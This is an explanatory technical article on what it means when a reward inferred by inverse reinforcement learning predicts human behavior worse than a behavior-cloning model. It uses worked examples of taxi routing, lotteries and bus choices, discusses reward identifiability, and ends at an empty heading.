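# What it means when an inferred reward predicts human behavior worse than a black-box model

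## Two ways to model the same human behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning methods use a record of what people did to estimate what they were trying to get. The estimate is a *reward*, a function that assigns a number to each situation or action, with higher numbers for those the person supposedly values more. Behavior cloning uses the same record to train a statistical model, nowadays usually a neural network, to predict the next action without estimating a reward. Both approaches produce a probability for whatever a person does next, so researchers can run them on the same people and see which predicts better.

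### A driver on a road network

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) studies route choice using GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who together drove more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks.

A *state* is the situation in which someone has to choose. For the taxi drivers, it is the road segment the cab is on, and the Pittsburgh map has over 300,000 segments. An *action* is one of the options in that state, such as turning or going straight at the next intersection. A *transition* is the step to the next state that the action brings about. Transitions on a road map are certain, but in other settings the same action may lead to several outcomes, each with some probability. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions, such as a drive from the airport to a hotel. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each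 action in every state. States, actions, transitions and a reward together make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the current state has to contain everything relevant to what happens next.

The reward in the Pittsburgh study represents a path's cost to the driver. Ziebart and colleagues assume that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and other factors, and they use road type, speed, number of lanes and sharpness of turns as proxies for these. They describe each path with 22 numbers (miles on each kind of road, turns of each kind), and its reward is a weighted sum of the 22. Inferring the reward means finding the weights. They assume the weights are the same for every destination, so each trip is evidence about the same 22 weights.

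### From behavior to a reward

Nobody observes the weights. What a researcher can do is guess them, work out how someone with those weights would drive, and compare that with the traces. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the version that matters most here, a loop with four steps:

1. Propose a reward. Perhaps a mile on a local road costs twice as much as a mile on the interstate, and a hard left costs as much as ten seconds of driving.
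2. Compute the policy that a person with this reward would follow.
3. Score the observed actions: look up the probability that this policy gives to each turn the drivers actually took, and add up the logarithms.
4. Change the weights in the direction that raises the score, and go back to step 2.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, step 4 is simple. Ziebart and colleagues show that the slope of the score with respect to each weight is the amount of that feature in the real trips minus the amount the current policy would produce. If the real drivers cover more interstate miles than the policy does, the weight on interstate miles goes up. The weights stop changing when the policy's totals match those of the real trips.

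Step 2 requires two assumptions about people. The first is the *planner*, the rule that turns a reward and beliefs about the world into intended actions. The usual planner is based on the generous assumption that the driver knows the map and looks ahead all the way to the destination. The second is the *noise model*, the rule for how often, and in what way, people depart from the planned actions. Some noise is necessary because without it, a single odd detour would have probability zero and would rule out a reward that fitted all the other data.

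The standard noise model makes the driver *soft-optimal*:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a))

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and Q(s,a) is the long-run value of the action, meaning its immediate reward plus the reward of what follows. The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs dividing by its total over the available actions, so that the probabilities sum to one. The number β says how closely behavior tracks value. Suppose a driver cares only about minutes, and one turn leaves 10 minutes to go while the other leaves 12. With β = 0.5 the better turn has probability 0.73. With β = 2 it has 0.98. At β = 0 the driver flips a coin, and as β grows without limit the driver becomes strictly optimal. The size of the mistake matters as well: at β = 0.5 a two-minute mistake happens 27 percent of the time, a ten-minute mistake less than 1 percent. (Many papers write the formula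 with a temperature, which is 1/β. Either way only the product of β and the reward counts, so doubling every reward and halving β changes no prediction.)

There is a choice buried in "the reward of what follows". Ratia and colleagues compute Q as though the driver will act optimally after the present turn. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of route and activity modeling, set out the other common version, in which the driver goes on being noisy. The value of a state is then

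V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s,a)),

with the sum running over the actions available there, and Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the expected V of the next state. This looks like a technicality, but Ziebart and colleagues have an example that shows it isn't one. Three equally good paths lead from A to B. Two of them share their first turn and split later. If the driver expects to act optimally afterwards, the two first turns look equally good and get half the probability each, so the lone path gets 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. Under the second version a turn with two good continuations behind it is worth a little more, and all three paths get a third. The reward and the map are the same in both cases.

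It is also unsettled what the noise represents. It could be error in people's choices. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) instead treats drivers as acting optimally, with choices that look random only because the observer can't see everything that affects their rewards. Tran and colleagues point out that the two interpretations produce exactly the same formula if those hidden influences follow one standard distribution. The interpretations would still imply different effects from giving the driver a better map.

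The inferred reward, the planner and the noise model together give a probability for each action. We call this combination the "reward-based model."

### Copying the behavior directly

Behavior cloning needs much less machinery. Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, built both kinds of model for taxis in Shanghai. For the cloned one they cut the trips into separate triples of road link, direction taken and trip context (chiefly the destination), and trained a neural network to make the sum

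Σ log π(a|s,c)

as large as possible, where c is the context. That is maximum likelihood, the same principle as in the loop above: choose the settings under which the observed actions were most probable. But the network's weights have no reading as preferences, and nothing in the procedure searches for a route. If drivers at some junction turn left 70 percent of the time, the network can learn the 70 percent without any account of why. A flexible predictor of this kind, with no reward inside it, is a "behavior model" or "black-box model".

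*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) relates behavior cloning to the reward-based method through the policies each can select. Both can maximize the likelihood of the same actions, but behavior cloning selects from some broad class of policies, while the reward-based method selects only from policies that are soft-optimal for at least one of its candidate rewards.

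The two methods also produce different outputs, which people use differently. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), a robot learns how to cross a city from an expert's example routes. The cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular intersection, and may fail at an intersection the expert never visited. The reward-based method might instead learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and a planner can then apply that preference to streets outside the example routes. Tran and colleagues similarly recommend behavior cloning for fast prediction and large-scale simulation near the observed states. They recommend inverse reinforcement learning for replanning when the destination or the network changes and possibly, subject to checks, for recovering stable trade-offs.

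### Scoring the two models

A flexible enough network could memorize every trip in its training data, so a fair comparison needs trips that neither model has seen. For example, *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses 19,359 taxi routes from Porto, with 13,551 for fitting and 5,808 for testing. The data is split by whole routes so that a model can't train on the first half of a trip and then be tested on the second.

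The usual score is *held-out log-likelihood*, which is the average log probability that a model gives to human actions it was not fitted on. It is measured in *nats* when the logarithm is natural. The score is zero if the model gave probability 1 to every action people took, and it falls as those probabilities get smaller.

On a hypothetical trip with three decisions, a driver takes a turn that is two minutes faster than the alternative, then one that is four minutes faster, and then, for no visible reason, one that is two minutes slower. The reward in the reward-based model depends only on travel time in minutes, and β = 0.5. The behavior model was trained on data in which many drivers turn off at the third junction.

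| Driver's choice | Reward-based model: probability | Log | Behavior model: probability | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes faster | 0.73 | −0.31 | 0.70 | −0.36 |
| 4 minutes faster | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.85 | −0.16 |
| 2 minutes slower | 0.27 | −1.31 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| Sum | | −1.75 | | −1.03 |
| Average per action | | −0.58 | | −0.34 |

The reward-based model does slightly better than the behavior model on the first two turns and worse on the third. Its average log probability is −0.58, equivalent to giving every action a probability of 0.56. The behavior model's average is −0.34, equivalent to a probability of 0.71. The difference, 0.24 nats per action in the behavior model's favor, is the *likelihood gap*. Real comparisons average over thousands of actions in the same way.

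Log-likelihood can separate models that are right equally often, because it takes into account the probability each model gives to what people do. Counting how often each model's top guess is right is simpler, but it misses this difference when people in the same state do different things. Suppose 70 percent of drivers go left at a junction and 30 percent go right. If one model gives left a probability of 0.70 and another gives it 0.99, both guess left and are right 70 percent of the time. Their average log-likelihoods are −0.61 and −1.39, because the second model is penalized heavily for each driver who goes right. On average, no set of probabilities can score better than the true ones, so a model gains nothing by overstating its confidence. Easy cases also dominate a count of correct guesses. Zhao and Liang found that about 80 percent of drivers took the shortest path on trips of fewer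 than 15 road links. However, a few actions to which a model gives probabilities near zero can largely determine its average log-likelihood.

### The reward never takes the test alone

In the table above, the reward-based model loses most of its score on the third turn. The 0.27 depends on a reward that counts minutes, a planner that correctly identifies the slower route, and a noise model with β = 0.5, so it doesn't by itself show that the driver cares less about minutes than the reward implies.

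Tran and colleagues make the same point in their formula for the probability of a recorded trip. It multiplies the probabilities of the starting state, each action under the policy, the transitions, and the GPS recording the trip as it did. The reward affects this product only through the policy, which also depends on the planner and the noise model. In their example, a traveler who avoids a toll road may dislike the price, but may also have a school run with a deadline, lack a suitable vehicle, or not know the route. The GPS record may also have a gap, or other travelers may have caused congestion. If the reward is flexible enough, it can fit the behavior in all six cases as if the cause were the traveler's preferences.

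In the Pittsburgh study, the score depended on the noise model. Ziebart and colleagues fitted rewards to the same road features under both of the noise models in the three-path example. The average log probability of a whole path was −7.91 under the model in which drivers expect to act optimally after each turn, and −6.85 under the model in which they choose among entire paths. If those are natural logarithms, the second model gave a typical path nearly three times the probability. The share of route distance that the predicted paths got right rose only from 77.3 to 78.8 percent. The paper describes the scored paths as withheld in one place and as training paths in another. It also fitted the second model over a restricted class of reasonably good paths, which may explain part of its lead. Still, the improvement doesn't show that taxi drivers want something different.

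A reward-based model sometimes predicts human behavior better than a behavior model does. Zhao and Liang report that their reward-based network predicted better than the cloned one, even for destinations missing from the training data. When the behavior model instead assigns higher probability to held-out actions, the inferred reward may be wrong. The reward may also be right and the planner or noise model wrong, or the reward-based model may predict worse only because it is less flexible. What the result shows depends partly on how far explaining behavior differs from predicting it. The question also matters in practice, because anyone who wants a machine to learn what people value and then act on it may need a reward that the machine can optimize, even when another model predicts people better.

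## The likelihood gap and its three readings

On the three-turn trip, the likelihood gap was 0.24 nats per action in the behavior model's favor. Three turns are too few to conclude much from, but suppose the gap held over a million turns. Its meaning would depend on what makes up an average log probability, and a large part of that has nothing to do with either model.

### What the gap consists of

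Let x be everything a model receives as input, such as the road segment and the destination. Let p(a|x) be the share of people who really take action a when the input is x, and q(a|x) the probability that the model gives to a. The model's *log loss* is its average log-likelihood with the sign flipped, so lower is better. Over many people facing the same x it comes to −Σ p log q, with the sum running over the actions. Adding and subtracting Σ p log p gives

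−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q).

The term −Σ p log p is the *entropy* of the choice. It is zero when everyone does the same thing and 0.693 nats when people split evenly between two actions, and no model with these inputs can have a lower expected loss. The term Σ p log(p/q) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL(p‖q). It is zero if the model's probabilities are the true ones and positive otherwise. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, interprets the same identity in terms of code lengths. For someone who relies on q, the ideal description of an outcome is −log q nats long, and the divergence is the average extra length caused by wrong probabilities.

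If both models receive the same inputs, the entropy is the same for both. Subtracting one loss from the other removes it:

gap = KL(p‖q_R) − KL(p‖q_B),

averaged over the inputs in the held-out data, where q_R comes from the reward-based model and q_B from the behavior model. So the fact that people are erratic doesn't by itself produce a gap. And because KL(p‖q_B) can't be negative, the expected gap is never larger than the reward-based model's own distance from the truth. A badly trained behavior model makes the reward-based model look better than it is.

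Each divergence combines two kinds of error. *Approximation error* is the error that remains at the model's best possible parameter values, and it is positive exactly when the model is misspecified. *Estimation error* is the additional loss from estimating those values with limited data. A reward-based model usually has more approximation error and less estimation error than a flexible network. With little data, the network can therefore predict worse than a reward-based model that is misspecified in ways the network isn't.

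Estimation error can even make a correct model predict worse than a false one. Cueva simulated noisy valuations of 50 lotteries by people who follow expected utility theory, which weighs the utility of each prize by its probability. He compared that theory with a rival in which people value money linearly but distort the probabilities. Each theory had two parameters to fit. He used five-fold cross-validation, which fits a model to four fifths of the data, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this for each fifth. The true theory predicted better in only 68 percent of 10,000 simulated data sets. Cueva attributes this to the two parameters of expected utility, which both bend the same curve. They are therefore estimated imprecisely, and the predictions vary widely.

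### A gap with nothing else in it

An example with unlimited data isolates the approximation error. People choose between two options in two contexts, A and B, which occur equally often. They choose option 1 in 90 percent of cases in A and 60 percent in B. The reward-based model uses the same reward difference between the options and the same β in both contexts, so it has to predict the same share for both. Its best prediction is 75 percent.

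Its loss is then 0.562 nats per choice. A behavior model that has learned the two frequencies has a loss of 0.325 in A and 0.673 in B, for an average of 0.499, which is the entropy. The gap is 0.063 nats, and more data won't shrink it.

The size of the 0.063 gap is hard to judge from the number alone. It means that the behavior model gives people's choices about 6.5 percent more probability, on a geometric average. Most of the 0.562 is entropy, which no model could have predicted, so the gap is a larger share of the part that a model could improve than of the total.

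### How much of the predictable part a model captures

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, propose dividing by what was there to gain:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best error).

The baseline is a naive rule, and the best error is the lowest error any predictor could reach with the same inputs. In the two-context example, a coin flip has a loss of 0.693, so the reward-based model's completeness is (0.693 − 0.562) / (0.693 − 0.499), or about 67 percent. If the behavior model reaches the best error, completeness is one minus the ratio of the gap to the achievable improvement over the baseline.

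The best error is hard to estimate. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate it in three domains, using experiments in which many people faced exactly the same situation. This lets them use a lookup table that predicts, for each situation, the average or most common response in the training data. The coin-flip errors in the table below come from an earlier version of the work, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, by Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019).

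| Prediction task | Baseline error | Theory's error | Lookup table's error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing lotteries (squared error) | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% |
| Games with no dominated action (share wrong) | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Games where joint payoffs favor an action outside the theory (share wrong) | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 68% |
| Games with one clearly best reply to random play (share wrong) | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
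| Continuing imaginary coin flips (squared error) | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

For the lotteries, 179 students in Zurich stated the sure payment they would accept in place of each of 50 gambles. Cumulative prospect theory models these answers with four parameters, using separate value curves for gains and losses and a curve that distorts probabilities. Its squared error is 68.43. Even a table of the average answer for each gamble does only slightly better, because the students gave different answers for the same gamble.

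The games gave each player three options, and the data contain 23,137 choices by people who were new to the game. The theory is a *cognitive hierarchy*, in which some players choose at random, some choose the best reply to random play, and others reply to a mixture of less sophisticated players. The theory's error is five points lower in the second set of games than in the first, but its completeness is the same because there was more to predict in the second set.

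In the coin-flip task, online workers typed sequences of eight flips that were meant to look random, and the goal was to predict the eighth flip from the other seven. The best theory, in which people expect streaks to reverse, improves on guessing by only 0.0008, though this is still 14 percent of the lookup table's improvement. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan, 2017) examines whether theories of this kind lack some crucial feature. Standard learning algorithms, given only the features that researchers in the field had already proposed, predicted almost as well as the lookup table. It seems that researchers already knew most of the relevant features, but their theories combined them badly.

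Economic theories sometimes predict behavior nearly as well as learning algorithms do. In *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, a review by Liang (2025), examples include some three-outcome lotteries and average cooperation rates in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Liang adds that the algorithms might have outperformed the theories with more data.

That caveat applies to most real behavior. No two taxi trips are alike, so there are too few repeats for a lookup table, and researchers must substitute a network's error for the best error. The network's error is normally somewhat too high, which makes the denominator too small, so measured completeness is an upper bound. If the behavior model in the two-context example only got its error down to 0.52, the same reward-based model would appear to be 76 percent complete.

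Completeness also depends on the baseline. Fudenberg and colleagues got much the same completeness for prospect theory with several baselines, but that is partly luck. Suppose the naive rule in the two-context example predicts the overall frequency, 75 percent, instead of a coin flip. The reward-based model predicts exactly the same thing, so its completeness drops from 67 percent to zero. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, chooses the baseline according to the claim being tested. It is the middle of the possible range for a claim about a typical member of a group, and the group's average for a claim about one person, since anyone who had observed the group could have predicted that average.

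Einsiedler's main worry, however, is that a high completeness score may come from fitting a theory's parameters to the same population it is scored on. Her *probabilistic completeness* instead draws the parameters from a distribution based on earlier studies and averages the error over the draws. On the Zurich students' valuations of gains, prospect theory kept 66 percent of its fitted completeness, expected utility 85 percent, and disappointment aversion 3 percent. These are shares of each theory's own fitted score, so they don't rank the theories, though prospect theory was still far ahead of disappointment aversion. It seems worth asking how well an inferred reward predicts without refitting, because a reward that predicts only after refitting on each new group doesn't carry much information from one group to the next.

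Cueva's refinement works with log loss directly. The best error becomes the entropy of people's choices given the inputs. The model's error becomes its loss at the best-fitting parameters plus a charge for flexibility: take every data set that could have occurred, add up the highest probability the model could give to each after fitting, and take the logarithm of the sum. A model that could have fitted almost anything pays a lot. In the lottery simulation the charge was 1.88 nats for expected utility and 5.12 for its rival, despite the equal number of parameters, and the corrected score picked the true theory 99 percent of the time. (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang instead keep flexibility as a separate score, *restrictiveness*, based on how badly a model fits synthetic behavior.)

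### When the comparison is fair

The entropy cancels only if both models have the same inputs, which is probably the easiest condition to break. Suppose the 60 percent in context B averages over two equally common kinds of people, one that takes option 1 in 90 percent of cases and one that takes it in 30 percent. A behavior model that is also given the kind of person can lower its loss to 0.397, which raises the gap from 0.063 to 0.166. The additional 0.103 comes from information that the reward-based model was not given. Conversely, if neither model is given the context, the best possible prediction is 75 percent, so the gap vanishes and the same reward-based model is 100 percent complete.

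The Zurich data show how large the effect can be. In their 2019 version, Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries. With the groups as an extra input, the lookup table's error fell from 65.58 to 55.45, and prospect theory's fell from 67.38 (the figure in that version) to 57.14. The grouped errors come from a subset of students and lotteries, so the comparison is rough. Still, when both models have the same inputs, prospect theory trails by less than 2 points, with or without the groups. If the groups had been given to the table but not to prospect theory, the gap would have been about 12 points.

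History is another such input. A reward-based model built on a Markov decision process receives only the current state, while a network may also receive the last twenty actions. In the coin-flip task, a table that used only the four most recent flips achieved 36 percent of the improvement possible with all seven. Either both models should get the history, or the state should include it.

The way researchers split the data also determines what the gap measures. Fudenberg and colleagues split their game data at random, choice by choice, so every game in the test set had also appeared in training. That suits their question of how much of the behavior in these games anyone could predict. With whole games held out instead, the lookup table would have no entry for them and would have to guess, while the cognitive hierarchy could still compute a prediction from the payoffs. Splitting by person raises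 the same issue for a network that has learned each driver's habits. No split is correct in general, but a gap from a random split is weak evidence about new people or new places.

The likelihood gap can also reflect unequal tuning effort. Liang describes the usual way to choose a network's settings, such as its number of layers, which is to compare them on a separate validation set and leave the test set for the end. The reward-based model should get the same search over features, planners and noise models. If a team tries fifty networks against one hand-picked list of road features, the gap partly reflects the extra effort spent on the networks.

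The amount of training data can reverse the result, even when the people and the theory stay the same. With all 21,975 coin-flip sequences, the lookup table's error is 0.2441. With a random tenth of them it is 0.2592, which is worse than guessing and much worse than the theory's 0.2492 on the full data. With 30 percent of the data, the table again has a lower error than the theory. Anyone reporting a gap should plot it against the amount of training data, because a gap that is still growing at the largest amount understates the approximation error.

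A gap also needs an uncertainty interval for the difference itself. The lottery errors of 68.43 and 65.58 have standard errors of 4.18 and 3.00, both larger than the 2.85 that separates them. The difference could still be reliable, because both predictors face the same held-out answers and an unusual batch will raise both errors together. Completeness can be even less certain. The coin-flip theory's error has a standard error of 0.0007, nearly as large as its advantage over guessing. Moving the error by that much in either direction puts its completeness anywhere from 2 to 25 percent, although Kleinberg and colleagues found the improvement over guessing statistically significant. With trips, the interval should come from resampling whole drivers or whole trips, because turns by the same driver aren't independent.

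The size of the likelihood gap depends on its units. For the same two models, a gap of 0.063 nats per action is 3.2 nats on a trip with 50 such choices, so the behavior model gives a typical whole trip about 24 times the probability that the other model does. The 1.06 nats between the two noise models in the Pittsburgh study were per path, and would be about 0.02 per turn if a path had 50 turns. Even "per action" is ambiguous on a road map, because many road segments have only one exit. Both models give that exit probability 1 and have no loss there, so counting as many of these segments as real choices would halve the gap per action. Completeness doesn't change with the units as long as all three errors use the same ones.

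### Three repairs

The two-context example meets all these conditions, at least if both models know the context. It has unlimited data, no tuning and no uncertainty, and the gap is still 0.063. So something in the reward-based model is wrong, but there are at least three ways to fix it.

With two options, the soft-optimal formula sets the log-odds of choosing option 1, log(p/(1−p)), equal to β times option 1's reward advantage over option 2. The observed log-odds are 2.20 in context A and 0.41 in context B. The choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the advantage, so we can set β to 1 in context A, which makes the advantage there 2.20.

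| What changes in B | Reward advantage in B | β in B | Believed chance that option 1 pays off in B | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward | 0.41 | 1 | 100% | 60% |
| The noise | 2.20 | 0.18 | 100% | 60% |
| The belief | 2.20 | 1 | 18% | 60% |

Perhaps people care less about option 1 in context B. Perhaps they care just as much, but B is rushed or confusing, so their choices track value only 18 percent as closely. Or perhaps they care just as much and choose just as carefully, but wrongly believe that the option delivers its advantage only 18 percent of the time and is otherwise no better than the alternative. In that case, the planner used the wrong beliefs.

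Without rounding, each repair reproduces the 90 and 60 percent exactly and closes the whole gap. The three repairs give identical probabilities to every future choice in A and B, so distinguishing them requires other evidence, such as what people do once they know the true odds, rather than a larger test set of the same kind. But the reward advantage in B is more than five times as large under the noise and belief repairs as under the reward repair. A machine that could provide option 1 to people in B at a loss of one unit of reward should do so if the problem was noise or false belief, but not if it was the reward.

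On a deflationary reading, the gap shows only that the original model was too inflexible. The model had effectively one adjustable number, the product of β and the reward difference, and it had to match two frequencies. Any second number that let the predictions differ between contexts would have helped. On this reading, "reward", "noise" and "belief" are just labels we give that number.

Each repair adds exactly one parameter, so counting parameters doesn't distinguish them, but Cueva's penalty does. A free reward in B can match any share. A free β can't be negative, so it can only match shares on the same side of 50 percent as in A. A false belief of this kind can only pull the share in B toward 50 percent. With equally many observations in each context, the large-sample formula that Cueva uses gives the noise repair a penalty about 0.7 nats smaller than the reward repair's, and the belief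 repair a penalty another 0.7 nats smaller. The belief repair therefore scores best, but its lead over the reward repair is only about 1.4 nats for the entire data set, even if the data set holds thousands of choices, which is weak evidence that people in context B have the odds wrong.

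## Whether the gap shows only that the reward-based model is less flexible

The argument that the likelihood gap shows only a difference in flexibility has little to do with people or rewards. A large enough network can produce nearly all policies, including many that a reward-based model can't, and real behavior almost never matches a policy the reward-based model can produce exactly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the field's standard models of behavior as well known to be misspecified in most applications. So with enough data, the network should predict better whether or not the inferred reward is right. If we would expect a gap either way, finding one is not evidence about the reward.

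Much of this argument is correct, but it wrongly assumes that reward-based models are inherently less flexible.

### A reward for any policy

Assuming that people are soft-optimal rules out almost no behavior without a further restriction on the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove this with a short construction in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

Take any policy π that gives every action positive probability, as the usual output layer of a neural network does. Choose any function V that assigns a number to each state. Let γ, the *discount factor*, be the weight that people put on the value of the next state, at least 0 and less than 1. Let E[V(s′)] be the average of V over the states s′ that the action may lead to. Now define the reward as

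r(s,a) = V(s) + (1/β) log π(a|s) − γE[V(s′)].

If V really is the value of each state, the last term cancels out of the action's long-run value:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] = V(s) + (1/β) log π(a|s).

Multiplying by β and taking exponentials gives

exp(βQ(s,a)) = exp(βV(s)) π(a|s).

The probabilities π(a|s) sum to one over the actions, so the right-hand side sums to exp(βV(s)). Dividing by that sum leaves π(a|s), so π is exactly the soft-optimal policy for this reward. Taking the logarithm of the sum and dividing by β gives V(s), as the formula for the value of a state requires. To complete the proof, Cao and colleagues show that the same reward has no other value function. The largest difference between two such functions could be at most γ times itself, and the smallest at least γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, both must be zero.

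On the three-turn trip in the first section, the behavior model gave a probability of 0.60 to the turn that was two minutes slower. With β = 0.5 and V equal to zero everywhere, the construction sets that turn's reward to 2 log 0.60 = −1.02 and the faster turn's reward to 2 log 0.40 = −1.83. A reward-based model with these rewards also gives the slower turn 0.60, because it treats that turn as if it were 0.81 minutes faster than the other.

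When V is zero, the reward is a rescaled log probability. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that searching over rewards of this form is equivalent to behavior cloning over the corresponding policies, both with finite data and in the limit of infinite data. Behavior cloning is therefore a special case of reward inference.

The construction works for every β and γ. It also works for any beliefs about where actions lead, because we can average V(s′) over the outcomes the person expects. A perfect match therefore doesn't confirm the noise model or the planner either. If drivers instead expect to act optimally after the present turn, as in the version that Ratia and colleagues use, we only need to divide π(a|s) by the probability of the most likely action in that state, and the rest of the construction still works.

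### What a gap in the limit measures

Given unlimited data and the same inputs, a soft-optimal model that can assign any reward to each state and action predicts behavior as well as the black-box model. Any gap that remains with unlimited data comes from a restriction researchers put on the reward.

The most obvious restriction is the list of features. The Pittsburgh model has 22 weights for a map of over 300,000 road segments. If drivers avoid one street because of its potholes, and potholes aren't on the list, no setting of the weights will reproduce their avoidance of it.

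Another common restriction is to let the reward depend on the state and not on the action. In the formula for r(s,a), the reward then has to come out the same for any two actions a and b in a state, so

(1/β) log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = γ(E[V(s′)|a] − E[V(s′)|b]).

This means the model lets people favor one turn over another only because of where it leads. With three actions per state, there are two such equations for every unknown value of V, and for most policies, no V satisfies them all. If the states are road segments, for example, the model can account for a driver who hates left turns only by lowering the value of the segment after the turn, which would also make that segment less attractive to drivers who reach it by turning right.

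A fixed horizon has a similar effect. Suppose people have ten steps left, three options at each step, and a reward that stays the same as the deadline approaches. Their policy can change from step to step, so their behavior has 20 independent probabilities for each state, while the reward has only three numbers per state. Cao and colleagues point out that there may be no reward that fits the behavior.

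Researchers also tend to use one reward across many situations. Ziebart and colleagues applied the same weights to every destination, whereas a network that receives the destination as an input can learn unrelated habits for each one. Using one reward for many people restricts the reward-based model only if the behavior model can tell those people apart, for example from their past trips. If it can't, an unrestricted reward can match their average behavior as easily as one person's.

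Dropping all these restrictions to close the gap would leave the reward undetermined.

### Equal fit, different advice

With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy has only n(k−1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. Behavior therefore doesn't determine the remaining n numbers, which are the values of V. On a map the size of Pittsburgh's, we could choose more than 300,000 numbers freely without changing any prediction.

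A two-step example shows why this matters. Every afternoon a man takes either a red bus to the market or a blue bus to the park, and he spends the rest of the day wherever he gets off. He takes the red bus 73 percent of the time. Let β be 1 and ignore discounting, since the day is short. In both rows of the table, the value of standing at the bus stop is 1.31 and the value of the park is zero. Only the value of the market differs.

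| Value of the market | Reward for riding red | Reward for riding blue | Reward for the market | Reward for the park | Better bus if the routes swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Red |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Blue |

In the top row he likes red buses, and in the bottom row he likes the market. Both rewards give the red bus a probability of 0.73 under the old routes, so no amount of data from those routes can separate them. Then the bus company swaps the routes. A machine that books his ticket should keep him on the red bus if he likes red buses and switch him to the blue one if he likes the market. Other values for the market would fit the old data just as well. If the market's value is 3, the value of red buses must be −2, and after the swap he should take the blue bus more than 99 percent of the time.

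Economists know this problem from Robert Lucas's critique of models fitted to past behavior, which Cao and colleagues cite. People's decision rules change when their circumstances change, so a good summary of the old rule may be useless for predicting the new one.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out everything about the reward that a soft-optimal policy leaves undetermined. The free choice of V corresponds to *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ of the state. If the reward may depend on the state that the action leads to, reward can also move from one possible outcome to another, as long as the average for the action stays the same, and outcomes that never happen can have any reward. Under the old routes, nobody reached the park on the red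 bus, so the reward for doing so could be a million. Skalse and colleagues prove that with rewards of this kind, the inferred reward may be essentially anything wherever the new dynamics differ from the old.

This hardly matters while the routes stay the same, because every reward consistent with the policy has the same optimal actions in the original environment. Potential shaping is harmless even after the swap if Φ(s′) is evaluated at the bus's actual destination. The table is wrong after the swap because it still assigns the old destination's value to the red bus.

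When many rewards fit the same behavior, one response is to choose among them by convention. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how accurately one can estimate a single reward selected by least squares. The convention gives the estimation problem a definite answer, but it contains no information about whether the man likes red buses or the market. Finding that out requires watching him after the routes change.

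### Letting the planner vary too

So far we have assumed a soft-optimal planner, but people aren't soft-optimal. Accounting for this by inferring the planner along with the reward makes the problem worse, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They treat a planner as any function that takes a reward and returns a policy, and they suppose that the observer already knows the person's policy perfectly. Then every reward is compatible with the behavior. The proof takes one line: for any reward, use the planner that ignores its input and always returns the observed policy. They also describe three degenerate combinations of planner and reward:

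- The planner ignores the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else.
- The planner picks the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else.

All of them reproduce the policy without error, and so does a reversed copy of any sensible account. For example, a man who wants to go to the market and is fairly good at getting there behaves the same way as a man who hates the market and is fairly good at choosing what he hates. Watching him after the routes swap no longer helps to tell the two accounts apart, because they agree under every timetable.

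The sensible account can't be much simpler than the degenerate combinations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy and takes little extra code, so no combination can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate combination takes only a few lines to build from the policy, so it must be close to the simplest possible. The reversed account is about as simple as the original, because it only adds two minus signs.

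This part of the argument is a proof, given a programming language that can express these steps briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the account we would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable account has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices count as irrational, so an account that settles these questions contains information that the policy doesn't. This seems plausible, but the case against simplicity doesn't depend on it, because the reversed account already shows that we can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite by preferring short programs.

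The penalty for flexibility described in the previous section has the same limitation, because it can't separate accounts that agree on the probability of every possible observation. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply them.

A gap of zero therefore does not show that the reward is right, because the planner and reward may have been flexible enough to fit whatever people did.

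### How much a model rules out

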